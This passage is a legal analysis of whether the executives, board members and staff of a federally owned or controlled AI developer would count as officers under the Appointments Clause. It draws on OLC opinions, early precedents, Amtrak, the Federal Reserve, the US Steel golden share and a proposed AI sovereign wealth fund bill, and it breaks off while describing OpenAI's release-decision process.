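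Under the power-to-bind definition, the deputy looks like an officer. In 2007, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) listed the power to arrest criminals and to seize people or property among its first examples, citing an 1823 New Hampshire decision that a constable held an office because he had those powers. Following a court's instructions would not change the deputy's status. However, OLC said it was not calling any particular existing position into question, and its 2025 opinion reaches the opposite result.

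The 2025 OLC opinion classifies the deputy as an employee. OLC judges significance by how important the deputy's own authority is within the government, not by how seriously an arrest affects the person arrested. *Steele* resolves the question if the marshal holds the power and the deputy acts as the marshal's agent under close instructions.

On Sotomayor's test the deputy is probably an employee too, though less clearly. A deputy who serves a warrant carries out a judge's decision, and a judge will decide what happens to the suspect afterward. An arrest without a warrant is harder, because the deputy makes the initial decision alone. Sotomayor also wanted to screen out people who have no power to "execute the laws", and a deputy who makes arrests does execute them. But she would still have required a final decision on the government's behalf, and an arrest usually only begins a case.

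The deputy's position is most uncertain under Thomas's definition. Someone with a continuing statutory duty to carry out court orders would seem to be an officer, whether or not the duty is important. But Thomas accepted that the First Congress had exempted deputies. Historical practice was less uniform than that exemption suggests. OLC's 2007 opinion lists deputy collectors of customs and deputy postmasters among the officials generally accepted as officers in the early republic.

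A court that followed Thomas would therefore have to ask whether today's deputy marshal is still the marshal's personal representative, as the exempt deputies of 1789 presumably were. If a modern statute expressly gives deputies the power of arrest, they resemble those early deputies less, and the case for officer status is stronger. Such a statute would also pose a problem for the 2025 opinion, because a deputy who gets power directly from Congress would not fit OLC's description of a subordinate who merely acts for a superior.

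## Whether running a business is an exercise of federal authority

A deputy marshal who makes an arrest is plainly using public power, even if the deputy ranks too low to be an officer. But most of the work at an AI developer, such as training models, buying computing power and selling access, would look the same whether or not the government owned the company. If the company is part of the government and its managers hold continuing posts established by law, their status depends on whether such business decisions can be significant authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States."

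Read literally, "authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" covers almost everything the managers do, because a federal corporation has only the powers that federal law gives it. Even when ordering desks, the chief executive would be acting under federal law. The word "significant" must exclude some of these activities, and *Buckley* accepted that people who are not officers may do work that is far enough removed from administering public law. But the Supreme Court developed the modern test in cases about regulators and judges, and it has not said whether running a business is far enough removed.

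An old English rule offers one way to separate business from government. In *King v. Burnell* (1700), a case about a censor of the College of Physicians, the Crown's lawyers argued that a man holds an office if he has "to do with another's affairs against his will, and without his leave." The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) showed in 2007 that legal dictionaries of the founding period repeated this rule almost word for word. Business normally works by consent, since a customer who dislikes the price of an AI model can do without it but can't opt out of a regulation. If consent were the whole test, commercial managers would rarely be officers, but the first American judge to interpret "Officers of the United States" applied the term to a man who mostly bought supplies and paid bills.

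### Marshall and the agent of fortifications

In *United States v. Maurice* (1823), the government sued James Maurice, an agent of fortifications, on the bond that guaranteed his performance, alleging that he had failed to pay out public money in his hands. Congress had authorized the President to have fortifications built, and the Secretary of War had appointed Maurice. According to the case summary in the Federal Judicial Center's *Circuit Court Opinions*, Maurice answered that the bond was void because he had never validly held the post, since the President had not nominated him and the Senate had not confirmed him.

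Chief Justice Marshall, who heard the case in a federal circuit court, agreed about the appointment but not about the bond. Maurice still had to account for the money, as would anyone who received public money by mistake.

Marshall reasoned that a person who contracts to perform a service for the government does not become an officer, but someone who performs continuing duties that the government prescribes may be one. He stressed that Maurice's duties were important because Maurice paid out public money and made contracts for the government.

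Maurice made no rules and decided no disputes, and his suppliers dealt with him willingly. The only party he could bind without its consent was the public, whose money he spent. A private builder's purchasing manager would have done much the same work. Maurice was also not very independent. OLC notes that he paid out money as Army engineers ordered. According to the Supreme Court's *Gratiot v. United States* (1846), the Army's 1821 regulations allowed it to require the engineer in charge of a site with no agent to do the agent's job.

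*Maurice* is the best precedent for treating a federal AI company's managers as officers. A manager who commits billions of dollars to computing power obligates the government far more than Maurice did. But the case is a single circuit court ruling, and Maurice was helping the President with a specific national defense task. A federal developer that builds models for the Army under a statute is in a similar position, but the comparison is weaker for one that mostly sells subscriptions to the public.

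### Contracts, money and property as public power

In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel drew on *Maurice* and similar cases to argue that the sovereign powers that can make a post an office include legal authority over the nation's contracts and supplies. They also include authority to receive and pay out public money and to set the rules for public access to government property.

*United States v. Tingey* (1831) is one of the weaker supporting cases. The Supreme Court treated the government's ability to make contracts, even without express statutory authorization, as one of "the ordinary rights of sovereignty." But every corporation can make contracts, so the case does not show that whoever signs for the government is exercising sovereign power.

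*Shelby v. Alcorn*, an 1858 Mississippi decision on which OLC relied, is more useful. A levee commissioner set the terms of construction contracts, sued to enforce them, handled large sums of public money and could in effect levy taxes to pay for the work. The court held that he was an officer, with powers that nobody could claim "except in virtue of a legislative enactment." Like the managers of a federal AI developer, he spent much of his time building things and paying for them. But he could also levy taxes, which a private construction firm could not, so it is hard to tell how much the contracts contributed to the result.

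Courts treated the receivers of insolvent national banks as officers when deciding who could sue in federal court, and these receivers also did a good deal of ordinary business. In *Platt v. Beach* (E.D.N.Y. 1868), for example, the receiver was suing to collect a debt owed to the bank from before he took over.

Handling federal money did not always make someone an officer. In *Browne v. United States* (1851), the federal circuit court in Massachusetts held that no law had created an office of navy pension agent, though the agent paid out federal pension money. Congress had made the Secretary of the Navy trustee of the pension fund, which allowed him to employ people to help carry out the trust but fell "far short" of creating an office. If the takeover statute gave a Cabinet secretary control of an AI company's budget, the company's finance manager could likewise argue that no law had made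 that position an office.

### What any private firm could do

The opposing argument is that work does not become an exercise of public power merely because the government pays for it. In 1806, the House overwhelmingly rejected a resolution by Representative John Randolph declaring that government contractors were officers and so could not sit in the House. One opponent pointed out that a man who sold flour to the army, or paper and quills to the House, received no power to use on the government's behalf.

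The executives of a private AI company that sells models to the Pentagon are in the same position as the flour merchant, who sold to the government. The debate is less helpful for managers of a company the government owns, because they are on the government's side of the transaction, as Maurice was when he bought for it.

Research is easier to classify as a service. In *Hall v. Wisconsin* (1880), the Supreme Court held that commissioners hired to conduct a survey were contractors who held no portion of the state's sovereignty. It compared them to people who repair public buildings or supply fuel and stationery. Training a model is much more like conducting a survey than like issuing a regulation, because completing a training run doesn't change anyone's legal rights, even if the result may be extremely valuable.

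Managing government property may also fall outside the Clause. OLC inferred from the 1822 Maine opinion about the timber agent that some of this work is "proprietary", meaning that the government acts as an owner rather than a ruler. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), the Supreme Court used the same word for voting the government's shares in a company. It still barred the territorial legislature from choosing the people who would vote the shares, whether or not they were officers in the strict sense. A lawyer defending an AI company's managers could argue that their work is proprietary, but this is not an established exemption.

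OLC has a firmer exclusion for "purely ministerial and internal functions," such as building security, mail and maintenance. It applies to work that neither affects the legal rights of people outside the government nor involves significant policymaking. Cooling a data center meets both conditions. Signing a long-term contract with an outside chip supplier fails the first, and deciding to stop publishing models might fail the second. The exclusion therefore covers a company's support staff more clearly than its senior managers.

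In its May 2026 update, the Congressional Research Service called it unsettled whether making grants or contracts for the government is significant authority. Many states and private organizations decide how to spend federal money they receive, or who else should get some, and the people who make those decisions are not appointed federal officials. This suggests that the authority is not significant. But a contract can bind the government and give it rights to enforce against a private party, and dividing up federal money may involve policy judgments that Congress left to an agency head.

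The form of the funding can affect whether an Appointments Clause problem arises. In 2003 Congress provided money for a fellowship program that a private corporation would run. President George W. Bush told the department concerned to treat the money as a grant to the corporation, which avoided the problem. A grant would probably help less if the AI company were itself part of the government, because the money would still be in federal hands.

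In 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel did not withdraw its view of contracts, but it emphasized the importance of a post's duties, which narrows that view's effect. A manager who can commit the government to a new generation of data centers may well be an officer, while one who can only order laptops is an employee.

### A power company that can take land

A federal AI developer with paying customers would resemble the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Congress created the TVA, a government-owned corporation, in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation and generate electricity. It sells power to about ten million people, mostly through local utilities, and sets its own rates. The President appoints its nine directors with the Senate's consent, and they choose its chief executive.

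Private utilities sell electricity all over the country. But Congress also gave the TVA the power of eminent domain, which lets it take land for a dam or a power line from an owner who refuses to sell, as long as it pays compensation. That fits the rule in *Burnell*.

The Supreme Court distinguished governmental from commercial work in *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a suit by a boater injured by a TVA power line. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous Court, described the TVA as a hybrid. Taking land was governmental, while producing and selling electricity was commercial, and people could sue the TVA over its commercial work much as they could sue a private power company. The case shows that the Court is willing to draw this distinction within a single corporation. But it concerned liability for accidents, so it does not establish that commercial work involves no significant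 authority under the Appointments Clause.

The distinction may not help the TVA's directors, because under the reasoning in *Freytag* one significant power can make the whole post an office. Their power to authorize the taking of land would make them officers even if selling electricity involved no federal authority. Congress avoided the dispute by requiring Senate confirmation, but that does not prove confirmation was necessary, and in 2025 OLC left open whether a constitutional appointment by itself makes someone an officer. If an AI company's charter allowed it to take land for data centers, its directors would face the same problem, however commercial the rest of their work was.

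### Buying bonds as government policy

Anyone with enough money can buy government bonds, but a federal body that buys them can still be exercising significant authority. The Federal Open Market Committee decides when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys and sells government securities. When the committee orders purchases, the banks that sell the securities receive cash and can lend more, so interest rates tend to fall. Sales have the opposite effect.

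Seven of the Federal Open Market Committee's twelve members are the Federal Reserve's governors, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. The other five are normally presidents of regional Reserve Banks. Commercial banks own the Reserve Banks, and some of each Reserve Bank's directors choose its president, subject to the governors' approval.

In *Appointment and Removal of Federal Reserve Bank Members* (2019), the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) concluded that Reserve Bank presidents are officers when they serve on the Federal Open Market Committee. The committee sets monetary policy by ordering trades on the government's behalf, which OLC regarded as significant authority. It can also make rules that bind the Reserve Banks, which OLC called "another form of sovereign authority." OLC reasoned that all voting members share the committee's power, so the presidents are officers even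 though they are a minority. It classified them as inferior officers with valid appointments because the governors together head a department and approve each president's selection.

A federal trial court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Melcher v. FOMC* (1986), describing the bank presidents as private individuals. OLC answered first that the Clause can apply to people outside the federal government, a position that is hard to reconcile with its 2025 opinion. Its second answer, which still stands, was that the committee is a statutory part of the government, so its members are federal officials while they serve on it, whatever the status of the banks.

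Unlike an investor, who buys bonds to make money, the committee buys them to change how easily the whole country can borrow. A federal AI developer's business decisions could also be used to carry out policy. For example, a statute might require the company to use its prices to spread AI through American manufacturing. A manager who set those prices would be doing work closer to the committee's than one who offered a discount to win customers. But few pricing decisions have effects comparable to those of interest rates, and OLC's opinion does not bind the courts.

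The bank presidents also run their banks, which lend to other financial institutions and provide payment services. OLC did not decide whether this work would make them officers, so it left open the status of a manager who runs a federally connected financial business but has no vote on monetary policy.

### An AI developer's powers, from pricing to military use

An AI developer's main powers can be ranked from the most commercial to the most governmental, although the wording of a statute could change the rank of any of them. The ranking is based on the assumption that one manager has the final say within the company.

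Setting the price of a subscription is clearly a commercial decision, since nobody has to buy the subscription. It would become governmental if the price bound people who had not agreed to it, as the minimum coal prices in *Sunshine Anthracite* bound an industry. If a statute let the manager choose which schools and hospitals qualify for free access at public expense, those choices would resemble the decisions about eligibility for public money that *Buckley* reserved for officers.

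Hiring is mostly internal, since a manager who recruits researchers does not alter any outsider's rights. But OLC counts the power to appoint people to other government offices as sovereign authority. A manager would exercise that authority by hiring an officer, such as the head of a unit with power to inspect rival laboratories. Being an officer would not be enough to let the manager make that appointment, because most officers may not appoint other officers.

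Contracts for computing power are the closest match to Maurice's work. A manager who picks machines from an approved list is doing routine purchasing, but the case for officer status is much stronger if the manager can commit the government to spend $20 billion over ten years. It is stronger still if the Treasury must pay when the company cannot. Congress could require a Cabinet secretary to sign each contract before it took effect. In 2007 OLC distinguished between work that has no legal effect until someone else approves it and decisions that bind immediately but that a superior can reverse. The signature requirement would therefore support treating the manager as an employee, though after *Freytag*, needing someone else's approval does not always make a person an employee.

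The next power is custody of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. If the weights are federal property, keeping them safe looks like protecting timber or guarding a building. However, OLC also cites an 1853 Attorney General opinion about officials who oversaw the distribution of military supplies as well as their storage. A custodian who copies the weights only on instructions is probably an employee, but one who decides which agencies, companies and allies may have them is setting the terms of access to government property, a power that OLC treats as sovereign.

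Publishing the weights is harder to dismiss as routine, even though private developers do it too, because the manager would be giving away a public asset that the government could not get back. The best argument for employee status is that publication imposes no duty on anyone. A statute could weaken that argument by allowing release only after the manager finds it consistent with national security. The public's access to the weights would then depend on the manager's determination under federal law.

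A federal company that closes the account of a customer who breaks its terms is enforcing a contract, as a private company would. The manager's power to close accounts becomes governmental, and resembles a licensing official's, if federal law entitles customers to access or if the penalty goes beyond the contract, such as a ban from every federal AI service. If the customer first gets a hearing with witnesses and rulings on evidence, the person who presides begins to resemble the judge in *Lucia*.

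Whether allocating scarce computing power is governmental depends largely on who owns the computers. Dividing the company's chips among its own projects is internal management. Ordering a private cloud company to reserve capacity for a defense project, with penalties for refusal, is different because nobody could claim that power without a statute, as the Mississippi court said of the levee commissioner's power. A manager who could issue such orders would almost certainly be an officer. To keep the manager an employee, Congress would have to give the decision to a properly appointed official and limit the manager to advising.

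If the manager is already a validly appointed officer, Congress may be able to add this power without a second appointment. OLC's 2019 opinion relied on a rule that officers may take on duties "germane" to the posts they hold. It also warned that the analysis would have been different if Congress had been making the bank presidents eligible for the committee for the first time. A challenger could argue that running one company's computers is not closely enough related to commandeering another's.

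Approving military use of a model can be a supplier's decision about the terms on which it will sell, as it was in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, or a government's decision about how its own forces will fight, such as letting them use the model to select targets. OLC treats command of military force as sovereign power even at the lowest officer ranks, because no private party could exercise it.

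If the law required the manager's approval before the armed forces could use a model in combat, the manager would share in the decision about how to fight. OLC's exclusion for internal work probably would not cover that approval, because the exclusion does not extend to significant policymaking, though the government could argue that the approval is internal since it binds only the Pentagon. The manager would have a better claim to be an employee if he or she only certified that a model met technical requirements set by military commanders, who then decided whether to use it.

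## Members of the board of directors

A manager who wants to spend $20 billion on computing power usually needs the approval of the company's board. The board acts by majority vote, so no director can give that approval alone, and a director who signed the contract without the others would normally not bind the company. It is therefore unclear at first how an individual director could exercise significant authority.

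### Why one vote can be enough

The Supreme Court did not discuss this problem in *Buckley*, although no member of the election commission could make a rule alone. The Court decided that only officers could exercise the powers the commission held as a body, and it applied that conclusion to the voting members. The accounting board case and the opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) on the Reserve Bank presidents likewise treated each voting member as an officer.

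If shared power did not count, Congress could avoid the Appointments Clause by giving every important decision to a committee. Justice Samuel Alito gave another reason to count it in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's second Amtrak case, *Department of Transportation et al. v. Association of American Railroads* (2015). He wrote that any member of a board "could cast the deciding vote" on a particular decision.

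Whether a director is an officer or an employee depends on the powers of the whole board. If the directors of a federal AI corporation had the final say on long-term computing contracts, or on who may have a model's weights, all of them would share in that authority, even a director who was always outvoted. If the charter gave those decisions to a Cabinet secretary and left the board to advise, the directors would probably be employees.

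### Part-time seats and disclaimers

Directors may be federal officers even though they often meet only a few times a year, and even if a charter declares that they are not.

The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid for people who cannot afford a lawyer, has eleven voting directors. The President appoints them with the Senate's consent for staggered three-year terms. In January 2005, President George W. Bush nominated Thomas Fuentes and Bernice Phillips for terms that would end on July 13. The Senate confirmed them on July 28, after those terms had ended. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Appointments to the Board of the Legal Services Corporation* (2005) that Bush could still appoint them, because the positions on the board still existed and the statute let each director serve until a successor took over.

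OLC's reasoning, though not about part-time work, helps show why a part-time position can still be an office. A seat that outlasts both its holder and its term is a continuing position, however rarely the board meets. The pension surgeon in *Germaine* also worked only occasionally, but he left no seat to fill. A court that followed Judge Branch's approach might still weigh it against officer status if directors received only a fee for each meeting.

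The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) also considered whether the President could dismiss the two directors. The statute let seven board members remove a colleague for misconduct or neglect, and did not mention the President. OLC declined to read that silence as a bar, because doing so would raise serious constitutional concerns, and concluded that the President could dismiss directors at will once their terms had expired. It had reached a similar result for Amtrak's directors in *Holdover and Removal of Members of Amtrak's Reform Board* (2003). Both opinions treat corporate directors much like other executive officials, but neither applies the test for officers. They are therefore evidence of how the executive branch thinks about directors, but do not settle whether directors are officers.

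The Corporation for Public Broadcasting distributed federal money to public radio and television stations. The President appoints its directors with the Senate's consent, but under its statutory charter they are explicitly not "officers or employees of the United States", and federal officials may not direct, supervise or control the corporation. Directors receive $150 a day for attending meetings and traveling to them.

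On April 28, 2025, a White House official emailed three of the five sitting directors of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting that their positions were terminated. They sued, together with the corporation. In *Corporation for Public Broadcasting v. Trump* (2025), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to issue a preliminary injunction. Congress had made the corporation subject to the District's law on nonprofits, which lets whoever appoints a director remove that director unless the corporation's own rules provide otherwise. The corporation's rules had no such provision until May 15, when the board amended them to require two-thirds of the other directors to agree to a removal.

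Moss did not need to decide whether the corporation was governmental or whether its directors were officers. A second suit might have required a decision. That July the government sued the three directors in quo warranto, which tests a person's right to hold a public office or franchise. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Ross*, Moss dismissed the case as moot on January 14, 2026, after the last defendant resigned from the board.

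The disclaimer does have some effect. Moss thought the President probably could not use the general law on federal vacancies to install temporary directors, because the corporation's statute says it is not an agency. A similar clause in an AI company's charter could keep its directors outside that law too, but after the Amtrak cases it could not exempt them from the Appointments Clause. The ban on federal control might help the directors more, since a court examining who controls the corporation in practice would have to take seriously a rule that officials may not give it orders.

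### Presidential appointees to a chartered corporation

A director whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent is the easiest case, because that method is valid for both principal and inferior officers. Directors chosen in other ways are harder. At Amtrak in 2015, for example, the Secretary of Transportation and the seven directors whom the Senate had confirmed to the board chose its ninth member, who was Amtrak's president.

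The freight railroads argued that the ninth seat on Amtrak's board, held by its president, violated the Appointments Clause. The majority left the argument to the lower courts, but Alito thought it was a serious one. An agency's heads must be principal officers. Alito reasoned that if a board heads the agency, every member must be one, because any of them might cast the deciding vote on a final decision. Principal officers need Senate confirmation, and Amtrak's president voted on the board without it.

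The government answered in a footnote that Amtrak's president was only an inferior officer because the other directors could dismiss him at any time. Alito doubted that this made him any less powerful in a tied vote, since the directors who had won because of his vote would be unlikely to dismiss him for it.

Alito also saw a problem if the government was right, because the board would have to be the head of a department to appoint an inferior officer. A department may not be "subordinate to or contained within" another part of the executive branch. Amtrak might not qualify, since an arbitrator chosen by another agency could settle its disputes over performance standards and the Secretary of Transportation could exempt it from some of its statutory duties.

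Alito also noted that officers must swear to support the Constitution and must receive a commission from the President, requirements that the drafters of an AI charter could easily overlook. The railroads said that Amtrak's directors took no such oath, and the government did not respond. Alito regarded the missing oath as a defect in the way Amtrak was run, not as a sign that its directors were less than officers.

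No other justice joined Alito's concurrence. It also concerns boards at the top of an agency, whereas the voting members of the health panel in *Braidwood* are inferior officers because a Cabinet secretary supervises them. OLC's view that the Reserve Bank presidents are inferior officers is harder to reconcile with Alito's argument, since their five votes out of twelve can easily determine a decision on interest rates.

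Congress would therefore face a trade-off in designing a federal AI corporation. If the corporation is independent of every department, its board may be able to appoint inferior officers, but each voting director, including a chief executive with a seat, probably needs Senate confirmation. If a Cabinet secretary supervises the corporation closely, the directors may be inferior officers whom Congress can let the secretary appoint, but then the board cannot appoint officers. Taking away the chief executive's vote would remove the problem of the tied board but would not settle who may appoint the chief executive to run the company.

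### Directors whom private shareholders elect

Congress might want private money in the corporation and offer investors some of the board seats. The first Bank of the United States is an early example of mixed ownership. Strada notes that when Congress established it in 1791, the government was to own 20% of the stock. That holding was far too small to give the government control, so we can learn little from the bank about a company that the government controls and private investors partly own.

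Suppose the President has permanent authority to appoint five of a national AI corporation's nine directors, and private shareholders elect the other four. The presidential majority helps make the corporation part of the government under the Amtrak test. The four directors elected by shareholders then sit on a federal board, and the Appointments Clause does not allow shareholders to appoint officers.

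The President's five appointees can outvote the other four directors only when all five agree, though the corporation's lawyers could say that they always can. If three of the five opposed a security rule for rival developers, the other two and the four private directors could still pass it by six to three. The rule would then be binding even though most of the validly appointed directors had voted against it.

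The lawyers might instead argue that the Clause does not apply to the four because they are private persons. This argument is weak under OLC's test, because a seat on the board of a federal corporation looks like a federal position no matter who fills it. It would also raise a problem under the private nondelegation doctrine, which Alito read in the Amtrak case as a complete bar on giving a private person binding regulatory power.

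The freight railroads asked the D.C. Circuit whether a government corporation may regulate when the President appoints only part of its board. In 2016 the court declined to answer because the railroads had already won on two other grounds. The first concerned the arbitrator's appointment, and the second was that due process does not allow a body to make law for an industry in which it has an economic stake. The due process ruling would be a problem for an AI corporation that wrote rules for its competitors, even if the Senate had confirmed every director.

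No court has settled whether privately elected directors can lawfully sit on a federal board. The answer probably depends on the board's powers. If the corporation only trained models and sold access on ordinary commercial terms, a court might decide that none of the nine directors had significant authority, and the shareholders could keep electing their four. If the board could regulate other companies, the privately elected directors should not vote on regulatory decisions.

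Congress could reserve such matters for a committee of the President's appointees. Or it could let the investors propose candidates and have a properly authorized official appoint them, much as the Federal Reserve's governors approve the choice of Reserve Bank presidents. This would be enough only if the directors were inferior officers.

### The government's director at US Steel

A seat on the board of a private company raises a different question, because the company's other directors and executives stay outside the Clause. In the best recent example, President Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy US Steel in June 2025, on terms that included a "golden share" for the government. This special share carries control rights and, in this case, no economic stake.

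Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, explains that the government's share in US Steel lets it appoint and remove one independent director and block certain corporate decisions. The government can stop the company from moving its headquarters, transferring jobs abroad or closing existing plants, and these rights have no end date. In September 2025 the administration used them to prevent the closure of a steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, that employed 800 people.

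In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) divided the powers between two officials that November. He appointed David Shapiro, the chief counsel of a Commerce Department office called the Investment Accelerator, as the government's director. He gave William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, the power to approve or block corporate decisions. Both men keep their roles only while they remain federal employees, unless Trump decides otherwise.

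Shapiro's seat on US Steel's board is probably not a federal office, because the company's certificate of incorporation created it and OLC's test requires a position within the federal government. The company remains private, and he has one vote on its board. His job at the Commerce Department is a federal position, but his board seat adds little federal power to it, because a single vote cannot commit the company or the government.

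If a court regarded the seat as an office, Shapiro's appointment would be legally doubtful unless a statute let the President make it alone. The golden share rests on a section of the Defense Production Act about foreign takeovers. That section lets the executive branch negotiate conditions to protect national security, but it does not obviously let the President appoint officers.

The veto is more significant than the board seat. Its holder can stop a company from doing something that its directors and shareholders all want, as happened at Granite City. The veto is not quite like a regulation, because US Steel agreed to it, but the government used its statutory power over the merger to get that agreement. S&P Global reports that the veto belongs to Trump or his designee while he is President and otherwise to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

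Giving the veto to Kimmitt was legally cautious, because an under secretary already holds a post that requires Senate confirmation. An outside adviser with no federal office would have been a riskier choice.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2026) argues that the golden share is legally sound. Its constitutional analysis focuses on whether the terms infringe the company's own rights and whether the government followed a fair process. US Steel would naturally raise those objections, but a customer or competitor would have more reason to ask who may lawfully exercise the veto.

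The same division would make sense if the government took a golden share in an AI developer. A Commerce Department lawyer could sit on the board and vote alongside the other directors, but a Senate-confirmed official should hold any power to block a model's release, particularly if a statute backed the veto with penalties.

### The commissioners in the Sanders bill

The Sanders bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would put the government's directors on many private boards. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including chipmakers, data center operators and model developers. Each company would issue new shares to give the government a 50% stake. A new fund would own the shares, and a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them.

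The commissioners would almost certainly be officers. The bill creates their posts, gives them five-year terms and provides for successors. They would decide how the government votes half the shares of the country's leading AI companies and whom it sends to their boards. In *Springer*, the Supreme Court applied the separation of powers to voting shares, even though that may sound like an investor's work.

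One provision sets a daily rate of pay for any commissioner "who is not an officer or employee of the Federal Government." This most naturally refers to commissioners who have no other federal job, though it could be read to mean that some commissioners are not officers or employees at all. Either way, the clause would not settle a commissioner's constitutional status, for the same reason that the public broadcasting disclaimer would not.

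The President would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. Principal officers must be appointed this way, and the commissioners would be principal officers because only the President would rank above them. But the President would have to choose each commissioner from a list. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would supply the lists for three.

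Congress can set qualifications for an office. Amtrak's statute, for example, requires the President to consider experience in transportation and to consult congressional leaders about the choice. The Sanders bill goes well beyond consultation and sets no minimum number of names for a list. If the Speaker submitted one name, the President could only nominate that person or leave the seat empty. A challenger would say this differs little from the congressional appointments in *Buckley*. Requiring several names, or letting the President reject a list and ask for another, would make the provision easier to defend.

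### What half the shares would buy

Whether the companies themselves would become federal depends partly on how many directors the government could choose. The bill requires the commission to fill as many seats as the fund's shares allow, but half the shares would not necessarily let it fill half the seats.

A company whose private shareholders own 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury. If the company has nine directors, each share carries one vote for each seat, and the candidates with the most votes win, then each contest would end in a tie if every private shareholder voted for the same nine candidates. But some shareholders do not vote, and if the owners of just 10 million private shares didn't, the fund's candidates would win every seat by 100 million votes to 90 million.

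Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. A shareholder then needs more than half of the votes cast to be sure of winning five of nine seats. With the same turnout, the fund would have about 53%, enough to guarantee five seats but not six.

Special classes of shares could change the count again. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, holds a separate class of stock that exists to let it choose directors. The bill takes half of each class, so the Treasury would receive as many of these shares as the trust already held. If such a class elected five of a company's nine directors and ordinary shares elected the other four, the trust and the fund would each have half the votes for the five seats, and neither could fill them without the other.

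| Nine-seat board, fund holds half of each class | Seats the fund could fill alone |
|---|---|
| One class, all private shares vote together | None, because every contest is tied |
| One class, 10% of private shares do not vote | Nine |
| The same turnout, with cumulative voting | Five |
| Trust class elects five, 10% of private ordinary shares do not vote | Four, with the other five tied |

In the last case, the directors already in the five tied seats would probably stay until they were validly replaced, so directors the trust had chosen earlier could keep control. The result would also depend on where the trust's rights were written. The bill taxes stock, and it overrides a company's charter so that the new shares can be issued. If a contract gave the trust itself a right to name directors, it is unclear whether copying the trust's shares would also copy that right.

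Even where the fund could elect the whole board, the company would not clearly meet the Amtrak test. Congress would not have created the company, and the bill is a general tax on a class of companies rather than a special law setting up one corporation. The fund's majority would also often depend on other shareholders failing to vote, whereas the test requires permanent legal authority to appoint most of the directors.

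If a company underpaid the tax, the bill would increase the government's holding through a penalty apparently meant to bring it to 60%. In the example, the government would then hold 150 million shares and private shareholders 100 million. The fund could elect a majority of the directors however the other shareholders voted, unless a special class of shares prevented it.

It is also debatable whether the holding is permanent. The bill's sponsors evidently expect it to last, since the government would receive half of every later issue of shares and the fund would make payments to the public every year. But while the bill provides that these payments do not require a sale, it does not expressly forbid the commission to sell. Under the reasoning in *Montilla*, the mortgage case about Fannie Mae, that freedom counts against treating federal control as permanent.

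The purpose of the shares, however, favors treating the company as federal. In the first Amtrak case, the Supreme Court stressed that the government controlled the railway "not as a creditor but as a policymaker." The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency. If they also held a secure majority, a court that emphasized practical control might treat the company as federal. If the fund held exactly half the shares, the company would more likely remain private.

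A ruling that the company was federal would create a problem for those who had sought it, because any directors elected by the private shareholders would lack valid appointments to a federal board, at least for decisions that involved significant authority.

### The fund's representatives

If the company remains private, the fund's representatives on its board might still hold federal posts. Their position would differ from Shapiro's at US Steel because an act of Congress would create their role and assign its duties. Representatives would have to advance the bill's public goals even when this conflicted with the company's financial interests. State corporate law could not prevent them from doing so, and nobody could sue them for pursuing those goals.

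These provisions make the role look established by law. The role would probably also be continuing, since the commission would need somebody in each seat for as long as the fund held shares. But the bill sets no term or salary for representatives. If the companies paid them as they pay other directors, a court that treated federal pay as relevant would have less reason to call them officers.

The authority of the fund's representatives is the most doubtful part of the case that they are officers. Under the power-to-bind definition, a representative who votes to raise a model's price or hire an executive binds a private company, not the public or the government. The case is stronger if the test is importance, because the representatives could together control the release of the most capable models in the country. Under Justice Thomas's definition, a continuing duty imposed by Congress might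 be enough if the role was federal.

The government could reply that representatives merely act for the commission, as line attorneys act for the Attorney General. That argument would be more convincing if the commission could instruct and overrule them. The bill does not explicitly give it either power, and it imposes the duty to pursue the public goals directly on the representatives, which probably takes them outside OLC's exception for people who act on a superior's behalf.

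If a court concluded that the representatives were inferior officers, the commission probably could not appoint them. The bill establishes the commission "within the Department of Treasury", and a body within a department is not a department. The Secretary heads the Treasury but has no part in choosing the representatives. The commission's lawyers might argue that it is a department because it is independent of the Secretary in practice, but the bill's wording counts against that argument.

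Congress could avoid the problem by making the commission a separate body or by letting the Treasury Secretary appoint the representatives. In either case, someone would have to supervise them closely enough to keep them inferior officers. Using officials who already hold federal posts might be harder than at US Steel, because another section of the bill bars an AI company from sharing a director or officer with "any entity" that is not an AI company. If that phrase covers government bodies, a Treasury official could not take a seat. The same section would let one person sit on the boards of two competing AI developers, although the commission may not use its votes to coordinate them.

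The commissioners would be an obvious alternative, since the Senate would already have confirmed them. One clause of the bill seems to expect them to serve, because it requires an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. But an earlier clause disqualifies anyone who serves on such a board from being a commissioner. The reporting clause may be left over from a previous draft, or "commissioner" may be a mistake for "representative." The prohibition is the clearer of the two provisions, and Congress would have to remove it before a commissioner could take a seat.

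## Executives, safety staff and researchers

A board that meets a few times a year leaves most decisions about a model to the people who work at the company every day. If the government ran an AI developer, their constitutional status would depend on what they may decide and whether anyone else has to agree. Private developers' policies are a reasonable starting point, because a federal company would probably inherit its staff and working habits from a private developer.

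### Who decides what at the leading developers

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then decides whether to release the model. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. During its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release.

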